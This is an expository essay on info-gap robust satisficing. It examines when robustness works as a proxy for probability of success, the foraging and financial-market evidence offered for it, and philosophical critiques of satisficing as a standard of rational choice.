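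Under the conditions of Proposition 1, coherence is little more than agreement between the rankings by robustness and by probability of success, although Ben-Haim describes it as a weak overlap in information, in which the info-gap model contains some information about the distribution and vice versa. The probability inequality means that r₁ is more likely to succeed. The info-gap inequality is equivalent to r₁ being more robust, because it requires r₁ to have some margin left at the limit of r₂'s robustness, where r₂ has none. Apart from ties, Proposition 1 therefore restates the proxy property without giving the decision maker an easier way to check it. It is useful mainly because it leads to special cases that are easier to recognize.

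Coherence does not require the info-gap model to resemble the distribution. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, raising r reduces the average value of q, but the info-gap model wrongly allows q a wider range as r rises. Suppose the loss is q divided by the square root of r and must not exceed 1. Raising r from 1 to 2 then increases the probability of success from 0.63 to 0.94 but reduces robustness from 1 to 0.71. If the loss is instead q divided by r², the same change increases both, because the larger r reduces the loss enough to outweigh the model's mistake.

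### When the decision does not affect the uncertainty

Proposition 2 covers problems in which neither the info-gap model nor the distribution of q depends on the decision. The other conditions are the same as before, and coherence then follows.

The proof is short. If the loss rises with q, each decision succeeds whenever q is no higher than its limit t(r). The decision with the higher limit can withstand a larger error, so it is more robust. It also succeeds wherever the other decision does, so it is at least as likely to succeed. (The probabilities are equal if q has no chance of falling between the two limits.)

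In Ben-Haim's example, one of two models of the world is true. A setting r between 0 and 1 produces a loss of 10r² if model A is true and 15(1 − r)² if model B is. The decision maker guesses that A has a probability of 0.3 and wants the expected loss to be no more than 3.

| Setting | Expected loss at the guess of 0.3 | Highest probability of A at which the setting succeeds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
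| r = 0.78 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| r = 0.70 | 2.42 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

An outcome optimizer chooses 0.78, which has the lowest expected loss if the guess is correct. But 0.70 meets the requirement wherever 0.78 does, and also when the probability of A is between 0.43 and 0.46. So 0.70 is at least as likely to succeed as 0.78, whatever the distribution of the unknown probability.

Sniedovich accepts that the proxy property holds when the ranking is the same whatever the estimate, but calls such cases trivial because the info-gap model is then unnecessary. In this example, the robustness calculation gives the right answer, but the decision maker could also find it by comparing 0.46 with 0.43 directly, without guessing the probability of A.

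For greater robustness to mean a greater chance of success, the loss must also change in the same direction for both decisions as the uncertain quantity increases. Suppose one crop fails if rainfall is below 500 mm and another fails if it is above 900 mm. If the estimate is 800 mm, the first crop is more robust, because it can withstand an error of 300 mm and the second only 100 mm. But if rainfall below 500 mm is more likely than rainfall above 900 mm, the second crop is more likely to succeed.

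Requirements that limit error in only one direction easily satisfy the conditions but can favour extreme choices. In *Linear Bounds on an Uncertain Non-Linear Oscillator*, Ben-Haim and Cogan (2009) study how to replace a complicated vibration model with a simpler one that never understates the real vibration. They prove that a more robust simple model is at least as likely to meet this requirement as a less robust one. In their proof, however, "more robust" means only that the simple model predicts a larger vibration. They recognize that a hugely exaggerated prediction would be useless, so an engineer has to decide how much robustness is enough.

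If the engineer also requires the prediction to be close to the real vibration, the theorem no longer applies, because the prediction can fail by being too high or too low. In lecture notes from 2020, Ben-Haim nevertheless claims too broadly that the proxy property holds for any loss that depends on a single uncertain number, provided that the info-gap model does not depend on the decision. Suppose the best estimate of a quantity is 50 and a forecast succeeds if it is within 10 of the true value. A forecast of 50 has a robustness of 10, and a forecast of 55 has a robustness of 5. But 55 is more likely to succeed if the true value is more likely to lie between 60 and 65 than between 40 and 45. X and Y are also a counterexample.

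### When the errors follow the same pattern

Proposition 2 does not cover A and B, because each option has its own unknown cost. Proposition 3 can cover them. It requires a standardization function, which converts q to a scale on which its distribution is the same for every decision. The function must be continuous and rise with q, and the info-gap model must measure errors on the converted scale. For A and B, the natural choice is to divide each error by its error scale:

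θ = (cost − estimated cost) / error scale

If θ has the same distribution for both options, the proof takes one line. An option succeeds if its cost is at most Gc, which is the same as θ being at most (Gc − estimated cost)/error scale. That number is the option's robustness, so

Ps = Prob[ θ ≤ ĥ ]

Since θ has the same distribution for both options, the one with the higher ĥ is at least as likely to succeed, whatever that distribution is. The table shows the chances of success at a ceiling of 150 for three possible distributions.

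| Distribution of θ for both options | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| Cauchy curve centred on 0 | 0.828 | 0.898 |
| Bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 | 0.010 | 0.159 |

The Cauchy curve looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or standard deviation. In the last row, both estimates are too low by four units of error, so the true average costs are 220 and 160. B has the better chance of success in every row, but in the last it still fails about five times out of six. The proxy property can therefore identify the option with the best chance of success even when that chance is poor.

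However, the two options must have the same pattern of errors. Suppose A's costs follow the bell curve in the first row, but B has a one-in-ten chance of a strike that would raise its cost to 200. B's chance of success is then at most 0.90, and A is more likely to succeed. An established technique with a long record of small errors may have a rare risk of this kind.

### Reducing many uncertainties to one

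Most decisions involve more than one unknown, but all three propositions require a single uncertain number. Ben-Haim considers this much less restrictive than it looks, because analysts can often combine the unknowns into one. His example is an investor who divides wealth between spending now and buying several risky assets, then later spends what the assets pay out.

The investor buys an amount rᵢ of asset i at a known price pᵢ and later receives an uncertain payoff qᵢ on each unit. If the initial wealth is w, the amounts spent in the two periods are

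c₁ = w − (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …)

c₂ = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

The investor wants the total satisfaction from c₁ and c₂ to reach some minimum. The purchases fix c₁, so all the uncertainty enters through c₂, and more of c₂ is always better. However many assets there are, the requirement becomes a minimum value for c₂. (With more periods, the investor can instead combine the satisfaction from all the later ones into a single number.)

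Ben-Haim models the payoffs with an ellipsoid, which gives a range for c₂ centred on the portfolio's estimated payoff, with a half-width of h times a combined error scale. The robustness is therefore the estimated payoff minus the required payoff, divided by the combined error scale. If the payoffs are normally distributed, the probability of success depends on the same fraction, but with the true mean and standard deviation in place of the estimate and the error scale. Robustness and probability of success are sure to rank portfolios the same way if the ellipsoid has the same centre and shape as the true distribution. The rankings can also agree when the match is approximate.

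For example, an investor spends 100 on two assets and needs a payoff of at least 95. The estimated payoff per unit spent is 1.10 for the riskier asset, with an error scale of 0.20, and 1.04 for the safer asset, with an error scale of 0.05. The investor assumes that the errors are unrelated. The figures in the last two columns hold if payoffs are normally distributed, with the estimates as their means and the error scales as their standard deviations.

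| Share in riskier asset | Estimated payoff | Combined error scale | Robustness | Chance of success if payoffs are unrelated | Chance of success if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| 10% | 104.6 | 4.9 | 1.95 | 0.974 | 0.952 |
| 50% | 107 | 10.3 | 1.16 | 0.878 | 0.853 |

Putting a tenth of the money in the riskier asset is the most robust of the three plans, and it is also the most likely to succeed if the payoffs really are unrelated. If the payoffs tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.5 (where 1 would mean they always moved in step), avoiding the riskier asset is more likely to succeed. The order of these two plans changes at a correlation of about 0.23, which could easily go undetected in a short record of returns.

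Combining the unknowns into c₂ makes their distribution depend on the investor's choice, because each portfolio has its own average payoff and spread. This is true even though the distribution of the individual payoffs may not depend on that choice. Proposition 2 therefore no longer applies, and the investor needs coherence or a common standardization. An analyst can always reduce a problem to one uncertain number by treating the loss itself as the unknown, but still has to determine whether the info-gap model ranks the possible losses as the true distribution would.

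### How could anyone know that coherence holds?

Ben-Haim reports that Lior Davidovitch's 2009 doctoral thesis at the Technion showed that a proxy theorem needs very strict conditions. Ben-Haim believes his own conditions are loose enough to cover many important decisions, but accepts that they may not hold in practice. The Technion's *Does Robust Satisficing Use Probability?* (2018) concludes that many systems have the proxy property and many do not. Neither source estimates how common the property is.

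Someone who knew the distribution could check for coherence, but would then not need a proxy. Ben-Haim answers that people and animals can arrive at coherent info-gap models by adaptation. Those with coherent models will tend to choose the options most likely to succeed, so they will survive more often and their habits will spread, whether or not they understand why the habits work. He adds that coherence requires much less knowledge than specifying the full distribution, so they could reach it by trial and error.

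This is plausible for decisions that recur many times under stable conditions, such as where an animal looks for food. Whether animals and markets behave this way is a separate question. It is a weaker answer for the one-off decisions info-gap theory was meant to help with. A government facing a new disease cannot wait for selection among governments to improve its info-gap model. And if discoveries change how people behave, as Shackle and Popper argued, a model that was coherent may not stay coherent.

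Selection can also be slow when failures are rare. With standard deviations of 30 and 10 and a ceiling of 150, option A fails about 5% of the time and B about 0.1%. A firm that used A for 20 independent projects would have a 38% chance of never exceeding the ceiling, in which case it might see no reason to change. A firm with a record long enough to reveal the difference could use that record to estimate the chances of success directly.

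Ben-Haim's point about limited knowledge is more useful to someone making a single decision. If the costs of A and B follow bell curves centred on their estimates, coherence depends only on the ratio of A's standard deviation to B's. This ratio is 3 under the analyst's error scales, but it can be quite different without changing which option is more likely to succeed.

| Cost ceiling | More robust option | Ratio of standard deviations (A to B) for which it is also likelier to succeed |
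|---|---|---|
| 125 | A | Below 5 |
| 135 | B | Above 2.33 |
| 150 | B | Above 1.67 |
| 200 | B | Above 1.25 |

The comparison also depends on the estimated average costs. If B's true average cost is 135 instead of 120, its chance of staying under 150 is 0.933 even with a standard deviation of 10, lower than A's 0.952. But a buyer who trusts the estimates and is confident that A's cost varies at least twice as much as B's can conclude, without knowing either standard deviation, that B is more likely to stay under 150. At a ceiling of 135, closer to where the robustness curves cross, the same judgement would not be enough.

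## Do animals and markets show that robust satisficers outlast maximizers?

If adaptation favours robust satisficing, as Ben-Haim suggests, we should see signs of it wherever competition has lasted a long time. Animals should often settle for less food than they could expect to get elsewhere, and investors for less profit. He finds such signs in how animals forage and in two puzzles about financial markets.

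### When should an animal leave a patch?

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes. A bird takes the easiest berries first, so its rate of gain falls the longer it stays, and at some point it would do better to fly to a fresh bush. According to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov worked out in 1976, an animal gets the most food per hour if it leaves a patch when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate, counting travel time, for the whole habitat.

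For example, suppose every bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the flight to the next bush takes two minutes.

| Minutes on each bush | Berries from each bush | Berries per minute, including the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.3 |

The bird should leave after three minutes, because a fourth minute would bring only 4 berries and the average is 4.8 per minute. If the flight took six minutes, the bird should stay for four.

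*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed 26 studies that allow a comparison with the leaving time that the theorem predicts. In 19 of them, the animals stayed too long on average. They left at about the right time in three, left too early in two, and erred equally in both directions in the other two. For example, bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% too long. Random mistakes would go both ways, so Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something important.

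The theorem still predicts the general pattern well. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that animals usually accept smaller rewards when searching for others takes more time or effort, but that they overstay in most studies, including those of humans, other primates and rodents.

### A forager that wants enough food

Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) offer an explanation based on robust satisficing in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*. In their model, an animal has t minutes left to feed and needs at least Gc joules to survive. It can stay in its patch and gain g₀ joules a minute, or use c joules to travel and gain g₁ joules a minute elsewhere. Its total gain is g₀t if it stays and g₁t − c if it moves.

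The animal has only estimates of the two rates, g̃₀ and g̃₁. Competitors may arrive in the current patch, and past experience may be a poor guide to other patches. The info-gap model allows each true rate to differ from its estimate by any fraction up to h. In the worst case both rates are lower than estimated by that fraction, which gives

robustness of staying = 1 − Gc/(g̃₀t)

robustness of moving = 1 − (Gc + c)/(g̃₁t)

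or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the animal has 100 minutes left, travel costs 100 joules, and the estimated rates are 10 joules a minute here and 12 elsewhere. The animal can expect 1,000 joules if it stays and 1,100 if it moves, so a maximizer moves.

| Energy needed (joules) | Robustness of staying | Robustness of moving | More robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Stay |
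| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Move |

The robustness curves cross where the energy needed is cg̃₀/(g̃₁ − g̃₀), which is 500 joules here. As the animal empties its patch, g̃₀ falls and so does the crossing point. If its need and remaining time stay the same, the robust satisficer should leave when

g̃₀ = g̃₁ × Gc/(Gc + c)

An animal that needs 300 joules therefore leaves when its rate falls to 9 joules a minute, while a maximizer leaves at 11. One that needs 800 joules leaves at 10.7, almost as soon as the maximizer. The model predicts that animals with modest needs will overstay the most. It never predicts that an animal will leave earlier than a maximizer with the same estimates.

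This result depends on measuring errors as fractions. An error of 10% is 100 joules for staying but 120 for moving, so the richer patch counts as more uncertain only because its estimate is higher. If both rates could be wrong by the same number of joules a minute, moving would be the more robust choice whatever the animal needed. Carmel and Ben-Haim note that one could instead treat the current patch as less uncertain than an unvisited one. That would be a better reason to stay, since an animal usually knows more about the patch where it is feeding.

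### How well does the model fit the evidence?

Carmel and Ben-Haim compared their model with 26 studies, 24 of which Nonacs had already reviewed. Animals stayed in patches longer than the marginal value theorem predicts in 19 studies and about as long as it predicts in four. The other three fitted neither model, because the animals either left too early or stayed too long in poor patches and not long enough in rich ones. Carmel and Ben-Haim conclude that most of the evidence supports robust satisficing.

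This is weaker support than it seems, because Carmel and Ben-Haim built their model to explain overstaying that biologists had already observed. The model also predicts long stays only when the animal's need is low, which they could not measure. They inferred low need because some of the animals had unlimited food and none died. But in other experiments, researchers kept the animals at 80–90% of their original body weight.

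Some of the same studies can test the model in more detail. Blue jays stayed even longer in empty patches when researchers had fed them beforehand, as the model predicts for animals that need less. The model also predicts less overstaying in a poor habitat. If the rate elsewhere were 8 instead of 12, a robust satisficer needing 300 joules would leave at 6 joules a minute and a maximizer at 7, compared with 9 and 11 at the higher rate. As predicted, woodpeckers overstayed more in a richer habitat, but pigeons overstayed more in a poorer one.

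### Does selection reward more than survival?

The evolutionary argument is that an animal that gets too little food dies, while one that gets more than enough is no more likely to survive than one that gets just enough. Habits that make getting enough food more likely should therefore spread. Small differences in the daily chance of finding enough add up over time. An animal with a 99% chance each day has a 37% chance of lasting 100 days, while one with a 99.9% chance has a 90% chance.

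The argument is clearly right in the simplest case. *Non-Probabilistic Betting* (Ben-Haim, 2011) gives the example of a squirrel whose present tree is sure to provide enough acorns. Moving to an oak that looks better but is uncertain can only reduce the squirrel's chance of survival.

In a harder example, Ben-Haim lets an animal divide its remaining hour between two sites. It knows that the first site yields one unit of energy an hour and estimates that the second yields 1.1, with an error scale of 0.1. If it needs 0.9 units, leaving the first site after 0.4 hours has a robustness of 2.67, compared with 2.11 for leaving after 0.1 hours. Leaving later succeeds if the second site yields at least 0.83 units an hour, while leaving earlier requires at least 0.89. Leaving later is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of the second site's possible yields.

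But the animal would do even better if it never left, because an hour at the first site is sure to provide one unit. If it needed more than one unit, the most robust plan would be to leave at once. This version of the model therefore cannot explain why animals stay somewhat too long and then leave. The 2005 model can, but both of its rates are uncertain, so the more robust choice is more likely to succeed only if the proxy property holds. The property holds, for instance, if the fractional errors follow the same pattern in both patches.

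Survival is also only part of evolutionary success. Suppose one animal has a 95% chance of surviving the season and raises two young if it does, while another has a 90% chance and raises three. The first will raise 1.9 young on average and the second 2.7, so the riskier habit will spread. A threshold describes success poorly when every additional offspring counts.

The studies that Nonacs reviewed suggest that animals may come closer to maximizing when extra food means extra offspring. In 21 of them, the animals were mainly trying to survive (or, in the case of parasitic wasps, to find hosts for their eggs), and they overstayed in 18. In the other five, they were probably feeding young or looking for mates, and they overstayed in only one. Even in that one, a study of starlings, the best prediction came from assuming that the birds maximized the energy available for their chicks' growth.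 Still, five studies are too few to settle the matter.

Carmel and Ben-Haim also cite Charles Darwin's observation that introduced species can displace successful native ones. They infer that the natives had only been good enough to beat their local rivals. But being good enough stopped protecting the natives when better competitors arrived. If an animal's requirement is to beat the competition, that requirement rises whenever the competition improves.

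### Other reasons to stay

Danger can also make it worthwhile to stay longer in a patch. Nonacs simulated animals whose patches might contain a hidden predator. The longer an animal stayed without being attacked, the safer the patch was likely to be. The risk of death was 10% in the first period and below 2% by the tenth, while each journey to a new patch carried a 5% risk. He calculated the behaviour that maximized expected fitness, given the animal's energy reserves and the danger. Animals that behaved this way stayed longer than the marginal value theorem predicts.

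The table shows how well animals following the theorem did, as a percentage of the fitness that the best behaviour achieved.

| | Fitness measured by survival | By food for offspring | By mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden predators and dangerous journeys | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| Conditions close to the theorem's assumptions | 98% | 99% | 91% |

Maximizing food intake was a much greater disadvantage when only survival mattered than when the food went to offspring. But the animals that did best also maximized something, namely fitness, using known probabilities and no info-gap model. The blue jays' longer stays after feeding are also consistent with maximizing fitness, because the simulated animals generally emptied patches further when their reserves were high.

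Most of the real experiments took place without predators, so the danger of predation can explain the results only if animals bring habits from the wild into the laboratory. Robust satisficing requires the same assumption to explain the behavior of animals that were in no danger of starving.

An animal may also stay to learn about its surroundings. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* lists this as a possible reason for overstaying, along with predators, energy costs and the presence of other animals, and suggests that a combination is probably responsible. Some overstaying may come from the difficulty of the task. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an artificial agent trained to maximize its reward also stayed in patches longer than is optimal under the theorem.

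### More recent experiments

Later work has made it harder to infer an animal's strategy from the length of its stay. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2019) models animals for which extra food becomes less valuable as their intake rises. The simulated animals behave almost optimally when food is scarce and overstay when it is plentiful. This resembles satisficing, but it requires neither a fixed threshold nor any calculation of robustness. Two different rules for deciding when to leave both produced long stays in these simulations.

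In a 2023 experiment, *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short but left too early when it was long. The early departures count against the 2005 model, unless the rats overestimated what they would find elsewhere. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* found that models based on the marginal value theorem explained the behaviour of mice better than three simple rules, such as leaving after a fixed time or a fixed number of rewards. Such rules might provide enough food with little effort, but they are not robust satisficing, so this result does not rule it out.

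Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from 68 people and eight rats. They found that a random element in each decision to stay or leave was enough to explain why the same individual left similar patches at different times. They also suggest that foragers may be compensating for this randomness when they stay too long.

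None of these studies settles whether animals are robust satisficers. A better test would vary how much food the animals needed and how uncertain they were about other patches, while keeping the average amount of food the same. The most direct comparison between robust satisficing and a rival rule is still the 2010 study of speed and accuracy summarized by the Technion, in which maximin did better.

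### Shares, bonds and foreign investments

The equity premium is the extra return that shares have paid over safe assets such as government bonds. Its size puzzles economists, because standard models can explain it only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. Ben-Haim offers a different explanation. His investor is a robust satisficer who cares about spending both now and later, and who divides money between shares, with an estimated return of ρ₁, and a safe asset, with a return of ρ₂. (A return of 1.07 means a gain of 7%.) Only the return on shares is uncertain.

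At the most robust division, moving a little money from one asset to the other would bring no benefit in the worst case that the plan can withstand. The return on shares in that case must therefore equal the safe return:

(1 − ĥ)ρ₁ = ρ₂, so ρ₁ − ρ₂ = ĥρ₁

If shares are expected to return 1.07 and the safe asset returns 1.01, the robustness is 0.06/1.07, or about 0.056. Ben-Haim notes that this is low compared with the usual 10–20% swings in returns on risky assets. He infers that investors settle for only slightly less than the most they could expect.

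The formula gives a positive robustness for any positive premium, so the existence of a premium does not test it. If shares returned 1.04, for example, the robustness would be 0.029. A test would need separate evidence of what investors require. Ben-Haim's further claim that maximizers would not demand a premium is true only of investors who treat their best estimate as certain. Ordinary expected utility theory predicts that people who dislike risk will demand a premium. The puzzle is that the premium it predicts is too small. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the puzzle has many other possible solutions.

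The premium also isn't evidence that satisficers last longer in the market. Ben-Haim argues that they are more likely to get an acceptable return because optimizers have zero robustness. But, as with option A, optimizers' robustness is zero only for the predicted return, not for an acceptable one. He also cites a 1984 study by Crain and colleagues in which firms with satisficing managers earned competitive profits. This suggests that satisficers can keep up with their rivals, but not that they outlast them.

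The other puzzle is home bias, investors' tendency to hold more of their own country's shares than standard advice on spreading risk recommends. Ben-Haim and the economist Karsten Jeske proposed robust satisficing as an explanation in a 2003 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Investors who feel less sure about foreign shares can gain robustness by keeping more of their money at home, much as an animal may stay in a patch it knows. Ben-Haim later lists home bias in his lecture notes as a sign that investors satisfice, but gives no supporting data.

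Maximizers could make the same choice. Suppose home and foreign shares have the same estimated return, the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, and the error scale is twice as large for foreign shares. With an ellipsoid model, the most robust portfolio has 80% in home shares. An investor who prefers less risk for the same expected return, and believes that foreign returns have twice the standard deviation, would also put 80% in home shares. Taxes and trading costs on foreign investments could increase the home share further for either investor.

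## Is robust satisficing a sound rule for rational choice?

How animals and investors actually choose doesn't settle how people should choose. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, psychologist Barry Schwartz, Ben-Haim and physician Clifford Dacso (2011) argue that robust satisficing should replace utility maximization as the standard of rational choice when nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes. They think most decisions in life involve this kind of uncertainty at least as much as measurable risk.

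Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing a college. The usual advice is to give each feature a weight, score every college on it and add up the results. But the student is guessing at the scores, and also at the weights, because a seventeen-year-old's interests may change. Nobody can tell the student how it will feel to study at a particular college, or whether its best biology professor will leave. The student could put a probability on each of these things, but Schwartz and colleagues doubt that the numbers would mean anything and warn that inventing them may be self-deceptive.

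A robust satisficer would instead look for the college that stays acceptable under the widest range of errors. If Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one, a field biology student at Brown would still have someone to learn from if one biologist left. Schwartz and colleagues say that this comparison involves no probability judgement, but it assumes that departures from the two colleges are comparable. If all three biologists at Brown were about to retire and the one at Swarthmore had just arrived, the student would be wrong to rely on the count.

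Schwartz and colleagues, like Ben-Haim elsewhere, argue for satisficing because information is missing, not because the human mind is limited. They consider robust satisficing a convenient shortcut if more research would supply the probabilities, and the correct standard if no research could. They admit that people will disagree about which decisions belong in which group, since even a throw of dice depends on small irregularities in the table.

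The argument for robust satisficing is most persuasive where it departs least from ordinary decision theory. For example, several excellent colleges may be too close in expected quality for anyone to rank, yet differ in how good they would be if things went wrong. Robustness is then a sensible way to choose among them. In other cases, the objection to inventing probabilities does not by itself favour robust satisficing, because Wald's min-max rule does not use probabilities either.

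Sniedovich adds, in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, that info-gap robustness is a measure of safety around an estimate, not of success across the widest range of circumstances. Option X in the earlier example is more robust than option Y, but succeeds over far less of the range. He traces the idea of seeking the widest range to a 1972 paper by the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues. The two measures of robustness face different objections, so it matters which one a defender means.

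### Does counting possibilities assume probabilities?

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the version of robust satisficing that Robust Decision Making researchers recommend, which is to choose a strategy that performs well enough across a wide range of plausible futures. They think its appeal comes from a worry about relying on best guesses, since a policy that is optimal on one set of probabilities may be disastrous on others that the evidence does not rule out.

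A single bad case cannot be enough to reject a policy, or we would have to reject almost every policy. The objection must be that the policy does badly in too many cases. But judging how many is too many requires a measure of the size of a set of possibilities, which may in effect be a probability.

Rosenhead's own definition shows how this can happen. An initial decision, such as where to build a factory, leaves some long-run plans open and closes others. Its robustness is

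number of acceptable plans still open ÷ number of all acceptable plans

Suppose 10 of 20 possible plans are acceptable, and one site leaves six of the acceptable plans open while another leaves four, so their robustness is 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who considered all 20 plans equally likely to be the one needed would give the sites a 30% and a 20% chance of success, which ranks them the same way. Rosenhead and his colleagues pointed out this equivalence themselves.

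Martin Starr's domain criterion, which researchers in Robust Decision Making cite as an inspiration, selects the option that has the best expected result under the largest share of all possible probability distributions. Suppose a risky investment pays 10 if a market grows and nothing otherwise, while a safe one pays 4 either way. The risky investment has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of growth is above 0.4. That is 60% of the possible values for the chance of growth, so Starr's rule selects the risky investment.

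Starr gave every possible value equal weight. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that such second-order probabilities average out to an ordinary one. If every chance of growth from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be correct, then the chance of growth is 0.5, so a decision maker who began by refusing to name a probability has ended up with one.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that weights on a set of distributions are probabilities only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is poor, the right state of mind is imprecise, and the whole set represents it but no single member does. On that view, the weights would measure how widely the set supports an option, not anyone's degree of belief.

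They also see two limits to this reply. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. And most analyses in Robust Decision Making count possible futures, exactly one of which will come about. The reply therefore fails for the most common kind of analysis. Even where it works, the analyst has to justify giving the members of the set equal weight.

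### Why info-gap robustness is exposed differently

Info-gap robustness is the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure, so the analyst does not have to count anything. The choice between X and Y also shows that the theory does not implicitly treat all values as equally likely, because someone who treated them that way would choose Y.

The analyst must still explain why nearby failures matter more than distant ones. Believing that small errors are more likely than large ones is not enough to justify choosing X because, under a bell curve centred on the estimate, X is more likely to succeed only when the spread is small. A decision maker who prefers X because it is more likely to succeed must therefore also have a belief about how large errors typically are. The proxy theorems describe the conditions such a belief must meet.

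In *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences* (2011), Ben-Haim argues that preferring the more robust option requires no belief of this kind. He disputes three successively weaker claims about what someone who prefers the more robust option B to option C must assume.

The first claim is that they must assume a uniform distribution. Ben-Haim replies that infinitely many other distributions would also make B more likely to succeed. He is right, but he shouldn't concede that a uniform distribution would always favour the more robust option, since it favours Y over X.

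A critic might then say that the decision maker must at least believe that the true distribution favours B. Ben-Haim answers that it would be enough to think this more likely than not, or to think it more likely than not that this is more likely than not, and so on without end, so no particular belief in the series is necessary.

However, the weaker beliefs are poor support for B. Suppose there is a 60% chance that B's probability of success is 0.51 and C's is 0.49, and a 40% chance that B's is 0.1 and C's is 0.9. The true distribution probably favours B, but B's overall chance of success is about 35% and C's is about 65%.

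The last claim is that the decision maker needs at least one belief from the series. Ben-Haim denies this too, but says that he is relying on plausibility rather than proof. He quotes John Locke's remark about a man who would sit still and perish because he had no wings to fly. Ben-Haim argues that people without probabilities still have to decide, and that an info-gap model contains some information about the world, so they should use it.

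This is a reasonable defence of using robustness when nothing better is available. It shows that someone can consistently prefer the robust option while refusing to name probabilities, which answers the charge that info-gap theory must contain hidden ones. It does not show that this preference is better than the alternatives, since a person could also avoid Locke's paralysis by following the min-max rule or by trusting the best estimate, which is information too.

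### Why not optimize robustly?

Starr's rule also shows that one can want robustness without satisficing. It selects the option that is best in the most cases, while robust satisficing selects the one that is good enough in the most cases. Of the two investments, a robust satisficer who needs an expected payoff of at least 3 would choose the safe one, because it always meets that requirement, while the risky one meets it only if the chance of growth is at least 0.3.

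Simon's satisficer saves effort by stopping at the first acceptable option. A robust satisficer compares all the options, so Simon's reason does not explain the preference for "good enough". Mogensen and Thorstad see robust satisficing as closer to the philosopher Michael Slote's view that it can be rational to take a good result while knowing that a better one is available without any extra sacrifice. But robust satisficers need not pass up the better result. If two builders offer fixed prices of 100 and 110 and the buyer's ceiling is 125, both offers have unlimited robustness, and the buyer can still take the cheaper one.

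Mogensen and Thorstad draw on voting theory to defend satisficing. They treat each probability distribution in the set as a voter and each policy as a candidate. Starr's rule then works like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every candidate they find acceptable.

In their example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon tax and subsidy to a tax alone, so the mixture wins. Then someone splits the mixture into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy. In the table, supporters of either version are assumed to approve of both, and the other voters only of the tax.

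| Policy | First choices | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tax alone | 40% | 40% |
| Tax with smaller subsidy | 30% | 60% |
| Tax with larger subsidy | 30% | 60% |

Under plurality voting, the tax alone now wins, although the voters' opinions of it have not changed. Approval voting avoids this. The difference matters for policy analysis because an analyst can divide almost any policy into any number of versions, and the recommendation should not depend on how they do it.

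The defence works only if "good enough" has a fixed meaning. Researchers in Robust Decision Making usually define it by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. Suppose higher numbers are better, and a policy is good enough if its result is within 10 of the best.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 50 | 50 | 40 |
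| Policy E | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Policy F | 57 | 57 | 0 |

If only D and E are available, E is good enough in all three futures and D in two. Adding F raises the standard in the first two futures, so E is good enough only in the third, while D is still good enough in two. Adding F therefore reverses the ranking of D and E. With a fixed floor of 45, E is good enough in all three futures whether or not F is available.

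Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that an unpreventable catastrophe is still a catastrophe, though a regret measure would record no loss. Their point also bears on *Robust Satisficing via Regret Minimization* (Zeelenberg 2015), which proposes that people may in practice arrive at robust satisficing by trying to avoid regret. If they do, their choices may change depending on which alternatives are available.

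An info-gap analysis already has a fixed threshold, the performance requirement, as long as the decision maker does not revise it after seeing the options. Satisficing is also harder to give up in info-gap theory than in Robust Decision Making, because a robust optimizer who measured distance would return to outcome optimization. Such an optimizer would ask how large the error could be before an option stopped being the best. In the running example, A stays cheaper than B for errors of up to 0.5 units, while B scores zero because it is not cheaper even when the estimates are exactly right. This rule would therefore always select the option with the best estimate.

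The rest of the voting defence does not carry over to info-gap analysis. Mogensen and Thorstad criticize rules that let one extreme distribution override the majority, and info-gap analysis lets the single nearest failure do the same.

They also acknowledge that approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than some other method that needs no threshold. For example, suppose the floor is 45, one policy yields 46 in each of 100 futures, and another yields 90 in 99 of them and 44 in the last. A robust satisficer picks the first policy, which is wise if 44 means ruin but very hard to defend otherwise. The voting argument shows why satisficing is better than Starr's kind of optimizing, but not why it is better than every kind.

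### The complete class objection

Many statisticians have a more general reason to doubt any rule that avoids probabilities, which is Wald's theorem that every admissible decision rule is a Bayes rule. David Fox, an Australian statistician who had published papers using info-gap theory, raised this in a 2009 letter on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, quoting a paper on ecological risk that cited the theorem. Fox suspected that info-gap theory was just a Bayes rule with a non-informative prior, meaning a starting distribution that favours no particular value. Gelman replied that he had not studied info-gap theory enough to judge it, but did not agree that working outside the Bayesian approach was pointless.

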